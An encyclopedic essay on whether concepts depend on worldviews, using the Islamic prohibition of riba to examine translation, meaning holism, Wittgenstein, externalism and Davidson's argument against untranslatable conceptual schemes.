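# Worldview-relative concepts and understanding between belief systems

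## What it means for a concept to depend on a worldview

A concept depends on a worldview when a person needs certain surrounding beliefs, values and practices to have the concept or apply it correctly. For example, the Arabic word *riba* is the Qur'an's term for a kind of forbidden gain. English translators usually write "usury" or "interest", but neither word covers the same cases. Philosophers and anthropologists have long argued over whether people with different worldviews can understand one another's concepts despite such mismatches, and what that understanding would consist in.

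### What riba covers

Riba literally means "increase". Nomani (2002), in *The Interpretative Debate of the Classical Islamic Jurists on Riba (Usury)*, counts four basic references to it in the Qur'an. One contrasts riba with almsgiving. Another warns believers against riba "doubled and multiplied", which many commentators connect with the pre-Islamic Arabian practice of increasing a debt when the debtor could not pay on time. The longest passage permits trade, forbids riba and lets a lender recover only the principal.

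"Usury" is too narrow a translation, because the most widely accepted reports of Muhammad's sayings (hadith) extend riba to barter. They name six goods (gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt), and riba arises when people trade any of these for its own kind in unequal amounts or with delayed delivery. Someone who trades two measures of dates for one on the spot has taken part in riba, even though nobody has lent anything. The classical jurists discussed riba mainly under the law of sale and extended it to loans only by analogy. They thought of a loan as an act of charity, and most of them let a borrower choose to repay more than the principal. The extra sum was a gift unless the lender had stipulated it, which made it riba.

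"Usury" in present-day English means lending at an excessive rate, but the Islamic prohibition of riba, as most jurists read it, applies at any rate. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Rulings on Usury-based Bank Transactions and Dealing with Islamic Banks* (1985), a resolution by a council of jurists from Muslim countries, treats any increase on a debt as riba if the lender fixes it at the start of the loan or charges it for more time to pay.

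"Interest" fits loans better, but it leaves out the dates and expresses no disapproval. It also covers transactions that many jurists allow. El-Gamal (2003), in *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance*, describes a customer who wants a car on credit. The Islamic bank buys the car from the dealer for cash and sells it to the customer at a mark-up close to the going interest rate. El-Gamal thinks any business student would class most such products as interest-based debt. The jurists who advise Islamic banks class this one as a sale and permit it. El-Gamal finds their position incoherent, and he may be right, but a translator still has to report how they classify these transactions.

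Most English translators of the Qur'an have rendered riba as "usury". Benazeer (2025), in *Is the 'Riba' Identical to Bank Interest?*, examined 94 English versions published between 1649 and 2023 and found "usury" or an equivalent phrase in 67, "interest" in 13, both words in 12, and the Arabic word kept in 2. Benazeer takes the meaning of "usury" from ten dictionaries that define it by excess, and concludes that riba means exploitative lending, not ordinary bank interest. The count doesn't establish this, because "usury" once meant any charge for a loan, however small, so an early translator who used the word may have meant what a modern one calls interest.

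Muslim jurists disagree about bank interest. In late 2002 the Islamic Research Institute of al-Azhar, a centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, issued a fatwa (a legal opinion in answer to a question) permitting deposits on which a bank fixes the return in advance. The sample account in the question held 100,000 Egyptian pounds and paid 10 per cent. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani (2002) dismissed the Institute's resolution on 30 November, two days before al-Azhar's rector, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, signed the fatwa. The Fiqh Academy also rejected it in January 2003.

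Most jurists side with Usmani, as Dawn's *Bank interest is not `riba`* (2009) concedes while arguing the opposite. *Riba and interest in Islamic jurisprudence*, a study of the legal manuals of the four Sunni schools, concludes that all four treat interest on loans, including bank loans, as riba. But the minority view also has a long history. Ebusuud Efendi, mufti of Istanbul from 1545 to 1574, defended interest-taking by pious foundations as a practical necessity. "The Islamic worldview" therefore includes more than one position on savings accounts.

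### Words, concepts, beliefs and worldviews

A word is a sound or written form that belongs to a language. A concept is what a person uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Someone who has the concept of riba can tell at least some forbidden trades from permitted ones, and infers from "this is riba" that the creditor may keep the principal and must give up the rest. Words and concepts do not correspond one to one. English "interest" and German "Zins" can express the same concept, while "interest" also names a state of curiosity.

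A belief is something a person takes to be true, and forming one requires concepts. Usmani, for example, believes that a fixed-return deposit pays riba. Tantawi denied this, but he needed much the same concepts to do so.

A worldview is a connected body of beliefs, values and practices through which a person or community interprets things. For riba, the relevant parts include the belief that God has revealed a law, the high value Muslims place on charity, the practice of almsgiving, the treatment of loans as a kind of gift, and the habit of taking hard cases to a jurist. Riba depends on a worldview in the sense that, without these, the list of six goods looks arbitrary. Meaning holists, who hold that a word's meaning depends on its links to many or all of the speaker's other beliefs, think this dependence reaches very far. People who share a worldview can still disagree. The Azhar jurists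 and their critics did, but they had enough in common to know what they were arguing about.

### Disagreeing, talking past each other, and lacking the concept

When two people seem to be at odds over riba, it pays to ask what kind of trouble they are in.

Sometimes two sides share a concept but disagree about whether it applies to a case. Tantawi accepted that interest on a loan is riba, but argued that a bank depositor is not a lender but an investor, who uses the bank as an agent and agrees a profit in advance. The Academy replied that the bank guarantees the money, that a guaranteed sum is a loan whatever the parties call it, and that a real investor would bear the losses. They disagreed about what a bank deposit is, and neither side redefined riba as it applies to loans. El-Gamal sets out the argument, with translations of the fatwa and much of the rebuttal.

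Sometimes people use one word for two concepts. Al-Jassas, a jurist who died in 981, held that riba had not kept its original meaning, since the Arabs before Islam did not know that selling gold for gold on credit was riba. A pre-Islamic merchant who said "this sale is not riba" would not have contradicted him. The English word "usury" has also changed meaning. A medieval preacher and a modern consumer lawyer can both call usury wrong but disagree about a loan at 3 per cent, because the preacher means any interest and the lawyer means excessive interest.

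Other cases, such as riba, are harder to place. The twentieth-century scholar Fazlur Rahman, whom Benazeer quotes, defined riba as an exorbitant increment by which a debt doubles several times over. Usmani counts every stipulated increase as riba. They sort loans differently, which suggests two concepts. But each uses "riba" to mean whatever the Qur'an forbids, and would call the other mistaken. One rough check is to give each side its own new word and see whether the dispute goes away. Here it would not, because Rahman and Usmani would still want to know which of the two things God had prohibited. Their disagreement is therefore real, even if part of it is about where to draw the concept's boundary.

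The remaining possibility is that one person lacks the concept. An English speaker who knows all about loans and barter may have no single concept, like riba, that covers both a late-payment charge and an unequal trade in dates. He then has no beliefs about riba, which is easy to mistake for disagreement. For example, a London banker who sees nothing wrong with interest has not rejected the prohibition of riba if he has never come across the idea. People who lack a concept can still learn it.

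### Translation, fluent use and endorsement

"Understanding" a concept can mean at least three things. The first is translation, which is stating in one language or conceptual scheme (the whole system of concepts a community uses to describe the world) what someone has said in another. A translation may run to a sentence or a page, so a concept may be translatable even without a single matching word. The second is fluent use, which is applying the word to new cases as its own speakers would. The third is endorsement, which is accepting the belief or evaluation the concept carries, such as the belief that riba is wrong.

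A person can have a translation of a concept without being able to use the concept fluently. The Counsel quotes the legal writer Saleh, who glosses riba as "an unlawful advantage by way of excess or deferment". This is true as far as it goes, but nobody could work out from it whether trading two eggs for one is riba. The hadith lists six goods, and the classical jurists extended it to others by looking for the property that makes those six liable to riba. According to Nomani, many Hanafi jurists pointed to their sale by weight or measure, whereas many Shafi'i jurists pointed to the use of gold and silver as currency and of the other four as food. Eggs are food, and people usually sell them by number, so the Shafi'i reasoning forbids the trade and the Hanafi reasoning allows it. This disagreement also complicates the idea of fluent use, because "as its own speakers would" has to mean as some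 particular group of them would.

People can also use a concept fluently without endorsing it. El-Gamal reprints the questions and answers that HSBC, a conventional international bank, used to introduce its Islamic car finance. The bank told customers that it charges and pays interest in the rest of its business. It then explained that money a Muslim invests must be kept separate from interest-based funds, but that money from those funds may finance a Muslim's car, because the buyer is not responsible for the seller's other dealings. HSBC drew this fine distinction in the concept's own terms, though it does not follow the prohibition itself. A committee of Islamic scholars ruled on the details, so the bank was partly relying on hired expertise. A non-Muslim lawyer who had drafted such contracts for twenty years would be a clearer example, and nothing about riba seems to rule such a person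 out. Philosophers dispute whether the same is true of every moral concept.

These achievements need not come in order, with translation first and endorsement last. Of the two translators in Benazeer's sample who kept the Arabic word, one firmly advocates the view that riba is bank interest, so he is unlikely to have kept it because he didn't understand it. Endorsement without fluency is even more common. The Azhar institute wrote up its fatwa because so many people kept asking whether they could put their savings in banks of this kind. They wanted to keep the law but did not know how to apply it. Nomani reports that even Umar, the second caliph, had doubts about what the prohibition of riba covered in practice.

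### Relative concepts, relative truth and relative morals

The claim that riba depends on a worldview is a form of relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* classifies relativist views by what is relative and what it is relative to. Conceptual relativity, in the sense used here, is the claim that the concepts people have vary with their worldview. Alethic relativism is the claim that the same judgment can be true relative to one framework and false relative to another. Moral relativism is the claim that acts are right or wrong only relative to a moral code. On this view, "it is wrong to sell people as slaves" is short for a sentence that names a code. That sentence is true if it names the United Nations' code of human rights and false if it names the code of ancient Greece.

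The relativity of concepts does not imply the other two kinds of relativity, although people infer them from it. For example, someone without the concept of riba can neither assert nor deny that trading two measures of dates for one is riba. Alethic relativism requires a single judgment that is true in one worldview and false in another, and a concept that exists in only one of them does not provide such a judgment.

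The British philosopher Bernard Williams held roughly this view. He thought that people can state certain truths only in a language whose speakers share a particular form of life. In his view, these truths remain true even when outsiders fail to recognize them. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "weak" relativism to distinguish it from alethic relativism.

Moral relativism does not follow either. Suppose that only people within a certain worldview would ever arrive at the concept of riba. A Muslim jurist can accept this and still hold that riba is wrong for everybody, including those who have no name for it. A secular economist who has learned the concept can also accept it, but argue that the prohibition treats harmless barter the same as harmful loans, and that this is true everywhere. Although they disagree about the prohibition, neither is a moral relativist.

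Moral relativism can also apply where the two sides share their descriptive concepts. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, would push a man off a footbridge if his death stopped a runaway trolley from killing five others, but Kantians, who refuse to use a person merely as a means, would not. Both have the same concepts of pushing and dying. A moral relativist says that the act is right by the utilitarian framework and wrong by the Kantian one.

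Some philosophers draw these distinctions differently. Carol Rovane defines relativism as the view that there are truths nobody can embrace together. Her example is the duty to defer to one's parents, which she says holds within a traditional Indian ethical framework but not within an American individualist one. By her definition, the claim that concepts belong to separate ways of life already comes close to relativism. But her argument also needs the premise that each belief is true within its own framework, which does not follow from people having different concepts. Donald Davidson challenged the idea of separate conceptual schemes, arguing that nobody can make sense of one that is wholly untranslatable.

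Outsiders can come to understand riba, but how much work this takes depends on who they are. Jewish law also bans charging interest to fellow Jews, and it has a partnership contract, the *heter isqa*, that lets a provider of money take a profit where a lender could not take interest. El-Gamal notes that this contract closely resembles the profit-sharing on which the founders of Islamic banking meant to build. A rabbinical lawyer would need to learn little to sort Islamic contracts well. A London banker would need to learn more, but might eventually sort them just as well while thinking the whole prohibition pointless. The question of whether people with different worldviews can understand one another's concepts is therefore too loose to answer without specifying the kind of understanding, the concepts and the people involved.

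## How surrounding beliefs and practices fix a concept's meaning

A London banker who wants to sort Islamic contracts as a jurist does needs more than a definition of riba. He also has to learn what follows from calling something riba, which other beliefs bear on the question, and what jurists do with the answer. Philosophers have looked for the source of a word's meaning in all of these, and they disagree about how much of a worldview a person needs to have the concept.

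### Inferences

The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom held that a word's meaning lies in its inferential role, the set of inferences people draw with it. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may sort colours as well as a small child, but it can't infer that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green, so it lacks the concept. Brandom includes in a word's role the inferences that lead people to apply it as well as those they draw from applying it. For example, a jurist who learns that someone traded two measures of dates for one infers that this is riba, and then infers that the person who gained may not keep the gain.

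Inferences can link a concept to distant ones in a few steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of "squirrel", which connects to "animal", then to "koala", and then to "Australia". "Riba" connects in one step to "God has forbidden it", and from there to whatever the speaker believes about God.

W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, attacked a distinction that might have stopped the spread, the one between inferences that define a word and those that merely report facts. He argued that experience never tests a statement on its own. Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there and sees none. He will normally drop the belief, but he could keep it by deciding that he had hallucinated. People can save any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs, and they can also give up any statement,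 including a law of logic. Quine concluded that nobody can divide statements into those true by meaning alone and those that depend on the facts.

This is a claim about evidence, and a claim about meaning follows from it only with a further premise. Quine considered one such premise, the verification theory, on which a statement's meaning is the way experience would confirm or refute it. If experience confirms or refutes only whole bodies of belief, then on this theory only whole bodies of belief have a meaning of their own. Someone who rejects the verification theory can accept everything Quine wrote about Elm Street without being a meaning holist.

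Some holists argue more directly from inferential role. They claim that some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning, and that nobody can find a principled line between those and the rest, so all of them must be part of it. Atomists reject the first premise because they think "cat" gets its meaning from a causal connection with cats, whatever else the speaker believes. Molecularists reject the second premise and think a word's meaning depends on only a small group of other words. Block (1998), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, gives the example of "chase", which a molecularist might say means "try to catch".

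### Changes of theory

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that scientists change the meanings of their words when they change their theories. "Mass" is the standard example. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's, mass and energy convert into each other, so the mass of a whole can differ from that sum. Two protons and two neutrons have about 0.75 per cent more mass when separate than when joined in a helium nucleus. A strict Newtonian would infer that a piece had gone missing, while an Einsteinian infers that the particles gave off energy as they joined.

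For ordinary objects at ordinary speeds, the two theories give almost the same numbers, and textbooks often present Newton's as a special case of Einstein's. Feyerabend replied that two different quantities can have equal values. He took Newtonian mass to be a property of a body alone, and relativistic mass to be a relation between the body and the observer's frame of reference. Most physicists now reserve "mass" for a quantity that doesn't vary with the observer, which weakens this contrast but doesn't affect the difference over helium.

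Kuhn and Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable, meaning that they cannot both be translated into a common vocabulary without loss. Not every new belief about mass seems to change the concept, since a physicist who weighs a newly discovered particle is surely still using the old one. Kuhn came to think that most of the words two theories share keep their meanings, and that the change affects a small group, such as "mass" and "force", which students have to learn together. The example therefore supports the view that meaning depends on a few central laws better than it supports full holism. By the same standard, the hadith that extended riba to barter probably changed the concept, while a ruling on one type of savings account probably did not.

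### Practices and certainties

Inferences and theories do not explain how anybody learns a first word. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a teacher who points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The definition is perfectly exact, but the pupil may think that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. He will understand only if he already knows something about counting. Similarly, someone can learn how to use a chess piece from "this is the king" only if he already knows what a piece in a game is. Wittgenstein concluded that for a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and he saw using language as part of an activity, or "form of life".

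A concept defined by a rule still depends on practice, because people have to apply the rule. For example, a teacher might write out the start of a number series and tell a pupil to continue in the same way. Any finite stretch of numbers fits several formulas, and an explanation of which one the teacher meant also needs interpreting. Eventually the teacher runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what he does. Communication works because people trained in the same way mostly continue in the same way. Wittgenstein says that they must agree in judgments as well as in definitions. He compares this to measuring, which we would hardly call measuring if the results kept changing for no reason.

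The six goods in the hadith on riba are a short series of this kind, and the Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists continued it differently when they came to eggs. Wittgenstein remarks that mathematicians don't quarrel over whether someone has followed a rule. Jurists do quarrel over eggs and bank deposits, but nobody contests other cases, such as exchanging dates for dates. If they disagreed about those too, it would be hard to say what concept they were applying.

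Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (1969, new edition 2025), which his editors made from notebooks he kept until two days before his death in 1951, discusses things people are certain of without ever having checked them. Lecture slides from the University of Hong Kong give as examples "I have two hands" and "I have never been on the moon". Wittgenstein compares such certainties to hinges, which must stay still for a door to turn. Together these certainties make up a person's picture of the world, which he calls "the inherited background against which I distinguish between true and false". Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, takes him to mean that people need these propositions in order to investigate anything, rather than arriving at them by investigation.

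A certainty can shape a concept without appearing in any argument that uses it. In the dispute over bank deposits, the Azhar jurists and their critics argued about agency, guarantees and loans. Neither side needed to offer evidence that the Qur'an is God's word, since whether a deposit pays riba matters to these jurists only because they already accept the revelation. Anyone who demanded that evidence would have been asking about something other than deposits.

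Hinges can change, however. Wittgenstein also compares the background to a river-bed, which shifts more slowly than the water running over it. Burwood (2023), in *The River-bed of Thoughts and Conceptual Change*, reads him as allowing for different world-pictures, either at the same time or one after another. In 1950 a person could be sure he had never been on the moon because nobody could get there. By the end of 1969 a few people had been there, so that reason no longer held, but almost everyone was still just as sure that they themselves had not.

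### Counting what two speakers share

If inferences fix meaning, we should be able to ask how much of a meaning two people share. The following table compares an invented jurist of the majority view, who speaks of riba, with an invented London banker, who speaks of interest. The blank stands for each speaker's own word.

| Inference | Jurist ("riba") | Banker ("interest") |
|---|---|---|
| A lender fixes an extra charge at the start of a loan, so it is ___ | yes | yes |
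| A lender charges a late debtor for more time, so it is ___ | yes | yes |
| Two people trade two measures of dates for one, so it is ___ | yes | no |
| Two people trade equal weights of gold and one delivers later, so it is ___ | yes | no |
| A bank buys a car and resells it on credit at a mark-up, so it is ___ | no | yes |
| It is ___, so it is not a gift | yes | yes |
| It is ___, so God has forbidden it | yes | no |
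| It is ___, so whoever gained by it may not keep the gain | yes | no |
| It is ___, so a court will make the borrower pay it | no | yes |
| It is ___, so the recipient must declare it as income | no | yes |

The two speakers draw ten different inferences between them and share three, or 30 per cent. This figure depends heavily on which inferences are listed and how they are divided. The speakers share both inferences about charges for a loan but none of the last four, which concern what God forbids and what people must do. If the row about dates is split into one row for each of the six goods, the list gains five inferences that only the jurist draws, and the share falls to 3 in 15, or 20 per cent, although neither speaker has changed his mind.

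Two jurists who differ only as Usmani and Tantawi did would both draw the seven inferences in the jurist's column, but only one would also infer that a fixed return on a bank deposit is riba. They would share seven of eight inferences, or 88 per cent. This figure is much higher than the banker's, which seems right, so the count does track something. But since no list of inferences is the correct one, the percentages measure at best how far two people will agree about a chosen set of questions, not how much of a concept they share in general. The count also leaves out hinges, which determine why anyone asks these questions.

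### The instability objection

If every inference contributes to meaning, as strict holists hold, then two jurists who differ over even one inference mean different things by "riba", whether their overlap is 88 per cent or 30. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this consequence as an objection in *Holism* (1992). Disagreement requires a single claim that one person accepts and the other rejects. On the strict holist's view, when Usmani says that a fixed-return deposit pays riba and Tantawi says that it doesn't, they are using different concepts and so don't contradict each other.

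If every belief about a concept helped fix its meaning, no one could change his mind either. A saver who reads the Azhar fatwa and decides that his account is permissible would change his beliefs about riba and therefore the concept itself, so there would be no single claim that he used to reject and now accepts. Reasoning would have the same problem, because a new conclusion would change the meaning of the words in its premises. People could fully understand each other only if they already agreed about everything and so had nothing to tell each other.

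Few people will believe that learning a new fact about something changes the meaning of the word for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle zoo doesn't seem to have changed what he means by "elephant". Yet the encyclopedia's *Notes to Meaning Holism* report that sympathetic accounts of holism, like critical ones, take this instability of meaning for granted.

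Holists who accept that every new belief changes meaning may be conceding too much. All of a person's beliefs could help fix what he means without each new one changing it, just as all the votes in an election help decide who wins, but one more vote usually leaves the winner the same. Strict holism needs the extra assumption that any difference in belief or inference makes a difference in meaning. Jackman, in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that a holist can do without it. Small differences in belief then no longer imply differences in meaning, but it remains unclear which differences are large enough to matter. The replies to Fodor and Lepore are partly attempts to answer this question.

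### Similar meanings

Many holists accept that no two people mean exactly the same thing by a word, and say that similar meanings are good enough. On this view, Usmani and Tantawi can really disagree about riba because their concepts of it are similar enough for practical purposes. Block describes this as replacing "same or different" with a gradient of similarity.

Sometimes the concepts aren't even similar. Someone who has never visited Omaha may share few beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, yet both can talk about the city. Fodor and Lepore's deeper objection is that similarity needs shared reference points. One of the matches in the table was that both speakers apply their words to an extra charge on a loan. But the jurist thinks of a loan as an act of charity, while the banker thinks of it as a product. If all their inferences count, they mean different things by "loan",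 so that row doesn't match after all. The same is true of every other row, so the strict holist's figure is zero. He can't describe two belief systems as 88 per cent alike until he has identified some items as the same in both.

This is a strong objection to counting shared beliefs one by one. A holist could avoid it by comparing the pattern of relations within each system without first matching any items, if that is possible. Eric Lormand proposed that each symbol has several meanings at once, so that some can stay the same while others change. Margolis and Laurence argue that this doesn't help, because the several meanings are unstable for much the same reason as a single one.

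### Selected inferences

Molecularists avoid instability by holding that only some inferences are part of a concept's meaning. If "riba" means a forbidden increase in certain exchanges, then Usmani and Tantawi share the concept and differ over a further question about banks. Most people would already describe their disagreement this way.

It is hard to say what puts an inference on the list. Quine argued that the usual explanations are circular. One can say that "bachelors are unmarried" is true by meaning because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, but then one has to explain what makes them synonyms. Applying to the same things isn't enough, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same things but differ in meaning. One could add that bachelors are *necessarily* unmarried, but Quine thought nobody could understand "necessarily" in the required sense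 without already knowing what it is to be true by meaning. Philosophers have since become more hopeful about separating truths by meaning from other truths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but they haven't agreed on how to do it.

A less ambitious version could treat the inferences that belong to a concept as relative to a purpose, much as Quine treats postulates. In a later addition to the essay, he allows that a logician can choose some truths as postulates for a particular inquiry, but says it is meaningless to ask which truths are postulates in themselves, just as it is meaningless to ask "which points in Ohio are starting points". Akeel Bilgrami's account comes close to this version. He thinks only the beliefs relevant to a conversation fix what a word means in it. When a host offers sugar with coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet, but not where it comes from. When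 a customer asks a cashier whether an account pays interest, the two need to share very few beliefs.

Bilgrami's account handles cooperation better than disagreement. When people disagree, they differ over something that matters to the conversation, and Bilgrami leaves that point out of the shared content. Usmani and Tantawi therefore share a concept of riba that leaves open whether bank deposits involve it. This shared concept no longer explains why one of them would open a deposit account and the other would not.

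### Reference outside the head

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker, a view called semantic externalism. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water" and still have been talking about different liquids. Externalism also explains how two people can both be talking about elephants even if they have different beliefs about them, because the animals themselves help determine what the word refers to.

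Burge extended this to social facts. In his example, a patient tells a doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong. His belief is still about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some ailment that only he calls by that name, because he uses the word as a member of a community and will accept the doctor's correction.

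Externalism gives Usmani and Tantawi something to disagree about without requiring them to have the same beliefs, but it isn't a complete theory of meaning. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once the name of part of mainland Africa and came to refer to the island through a mistake, so a chain of use going back to the first naming can't be all that determines what a name refers to. Somebody who introduces a word by pointing at a cat might also be naming cats, animals or pets, and it takes further beliefs to settle which. Nor can pointing fix the meaning of words such as "unless", which have no object to point at.

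Two people can also refer to the same thing without sharing a concept, as when the jurist and the banker point to the same £50 on a loan statement. Some philosophers therefore divide meaning into a "wide" part, which is reference, and a "narrow" part, which is inferential role. The wide part then supplies the fixed points that the similarity reply lacked, because two people's inferences count as alike when they are about the same things. Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two parts together, since if they are independent, a word could have the inferential role of "water" and refer to the number four.

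### Sin and honour

Putnam's version of externalism works best for natural kinds such as water and gold, where a sample has a hidden structure for scientists to discover. Nobody can send a sin to a laboratory. Many believers would say that something outside human opinion does fix what counts as sin, namely the will of God. Two Christians who disagree about gambling can then be disagreeing about one thing, and an atheist who accepts the definition can say that there are no sins. But they have a common subject only because they all infer "it offends God" from "it is a sin". The anchor is a selected inference, and it is available only to people who know enough about the worldview to understand "God". "Riba", understood as whatever the Qur'an forbids under that name, works in much the same way. (Whether words like "wrong" have an anchor that holds for everyone is a separate question.)

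Burge's version applies more readily here because it requires recognised experts rather than hidden structures. A Muslim saver who thinks that riba covers only exorbitant rates can defer to a jurist, as the patient defers to his doctor. Deference is harder when the experts disagree. The Azhar institute and the Fiqh Academy gave opposite rulings, so the saver has to choose which community's usage counts before he can get an answer.

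There may be no expert to ask about honour. An army officer around 1800 who calls someone a man of honour might infer that the man will fight a duel if insulted, while a Quaker merchant, who thinks duelling wicked, might infer that he will pay his debts. They have no sample of honour to test, and no text or council that both would obey. It isn't clear whether they have two views of the same concept or two different concepts, and looking at what the word refers to does little to settle this.

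The officer and the merchant can still agree on particular cases. Both may know a man who informed on his friend for money, and both may say that he has no honour. Wittgenstein thought communication required this kind of agreement in judgments. It also provides some of the fixed points Fodor and Lepore asked for, since the officer and the merchant can pick out the same man without first agreeing on a definition of honour. Whether this agreement is enough depends on what they want to do. It may be enough for deciding whom to trust with a loan, but neither can use it to predict what the other will say about a challenge to a duel, because people who agree on the old cases can still disagree about the next one, as the jurists did about eggs.

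## Whether two languages could be wholly untranslatable

The officer and the Quaker merchant can pick out the same man partly because they both speak English. Quine asked how translation could begin between two people with no language, interpreter or history in common. Donald Davidson used his question to argue against the most extreme claim about worldviews, that two communities might describe the world in languages that nobody could translate into each other at all.

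### Quine's linguist

Quine imagines a linguist living among people whose language no outsider has studied. She can observe only what happens around a speaker and how he behaves. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess.

Listening won't get the linguist much further. Suppose the language has separate one-word sentences for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will say only one of them, so she can't tell that he would have accepted the other two. She has to ask him, and for that she needs to recognise "yes" and "no". Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him, since he will probably answer "yes" to most of them. She can then try "Gavagai?" on rabbits, owls and other things until she can predict his answers.

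By then she knows when he accepts the sentence, but she still doesn't know what "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a second linguist who writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" and finds that the speaker's answers fit this translation equally well. The second linguist might point to the ear and then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out parts, because an ear isn't a foot. But he can keep his translation if he decides that the words he took to mean "is the same as" really mean "is part of the same animal as". He can save any one hypothesis by changing others, as with the missing houses on Elm Street.

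Quine concluded that neither manual of translation is the right one. He meant that there is no fact about which is right, not just that the linguists lack the evidence to choose. This conclusion depends on the premise that meaning involves nothing beyond what other people could observe of a speaker's behaviour. Quine thought the premise unavoidable. In a 1987 article quoted in Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA*, he wrote that psychologists may or may not be behaviourists but "in linguistics one has no choice", because people learn a language by observing how others use it and letting others correct them. Someone could accept this account of learning and still think that something else favours the translation "rabbit" over "rabbit-parts", such as the way human brains pick out objects, or patterns in the world itself (the hope behind the mathematical idea of natural latents).

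Whether or not Quine was right, his linguists have too many translations. Each manual covers the whole language, and if both linguists go hunting with the speaker, all three will chase the same animal, so this kind of indeterminacy doesn't cut communities off from one another. A London banker trying to understand riba has the opposite problem, because no English word fits. Thomas Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, thought that Quine's arguments could just as well lead to the conclusion that there is often no translation at all. In his view, Quine found too many translations only because he assumed that any language can express whatever another can. Kuhn had in mind certain statements in old scientific texts, while Davidson asked whether a whole language could be untranslatable.

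### Languages and schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. He reasons that people with different schemes must speak different languages, but people who speak different languages may share a scheme if someone can translate between them. On this account, two schemes would differ completely if no significant range of sentences in the languages of one could be translated into the languages of the other.

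A quick argument against wholly untranslatable languages is that any evidence that we can't translate an activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true, but he won't assume it, because that would make "translatable" part of the definition of "language". Translatability would also be a poor test of whether something is a language. Sankey (1990) points out in *In defence of untranslatability* that people can recognise codes before they break them, and dead languages before they can read them. Archaeologists knew for decades that the Linear B tablets from Crete bore writing before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. But the language turned out to be Greek, so the case doesn't show that people could recognise a language they could never translate.

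Two languages might be wholly untranslatable even though a chain of translations connects them. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but the differences add up until nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian seemed to tell us so, Davidson argues, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian. But if our translations of everything else the Saturnian said had worked for years, we would have good reason to believe him about Plutonian too, though we still couldn't say what any Plutonian sentence meant.

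### Organising and fitting

Davidson wants an account of what a language is that doesn't mention translation, so that he can ask whether it leaves room for an untranslatable language. He finds the materials for one in Kuhn, Feyerabend, Quine and Benjamin Lee Whorf, a linguist who held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics alien to English speakers. He thinks they all contrast a scheme with something neutral outside it, either the world or experience, which the scheme "organizes" or "fits".

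Nobody can organise a single thing unless it contains other things. A person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and he would be bewildered if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it, and we can say that another language sorts them differently only if we can identify those things. For example, the jurist's language groups an unequal trade in dates with a late-payment charge, and the banker's doesn't. We can say this because both have words for dates, debts and days. Davidson applies the same reasoning to experience. If it consists of events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, a language that organises those events must be very like our own.

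Sankey objects that finding out how another language sorts things requires understanding it, but not necessarily translating it. Davidson assumes that understanding requires translation, which is part of what he has to prove. Sankey also distinguishes what makes something a language from how anyone would recognise one. The speakers of a wholly untranslatable language might be sorting things even if nobody could tell that they were. This second objection leaves open the possibility of such a language but gives no reason to think that one exists.

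The metaphor of fitting applies to whole sentences and theories. A theory can fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false, so Davidson considers a theory that fits all possible evidence. He argues that saying a theory does this is just saying that it is true. An alternative scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable".

Real theories don't meet this description. Sankey mentions the theory that burning things give off a substance, phlogiston, and Lavoisier's rival theory of oxygen. Both were false to some degree, and neither fitted all the evidence. People can therefore call two theories, or two religious doctrines, mutually untranslatable without calling either of them true. But this doesn't settle Davidson's question. If a sentence has no translation, neither does its denial, and ordinarily one of the two is true, so anyone who believes in untranslatable sentences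 still has to make sense of untranslatable truths.

### Truth and translation

Davidson thinks nobody can make sense of them, and his reason comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proposed a test for any theory of truth for a particular language, which he called Convention T. For every sentence of the language, the theory must yield a statement like this one:

"Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

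The left side names the sentence, and the right side translates it into the language of the person stating the theory. If the sentence is already in that language, the right side just repeats it. Davidson thinks Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. Because the test relies on translation, he concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to languages, independently of translation. If so, we can't make sense of the phrase "true but not translatable".

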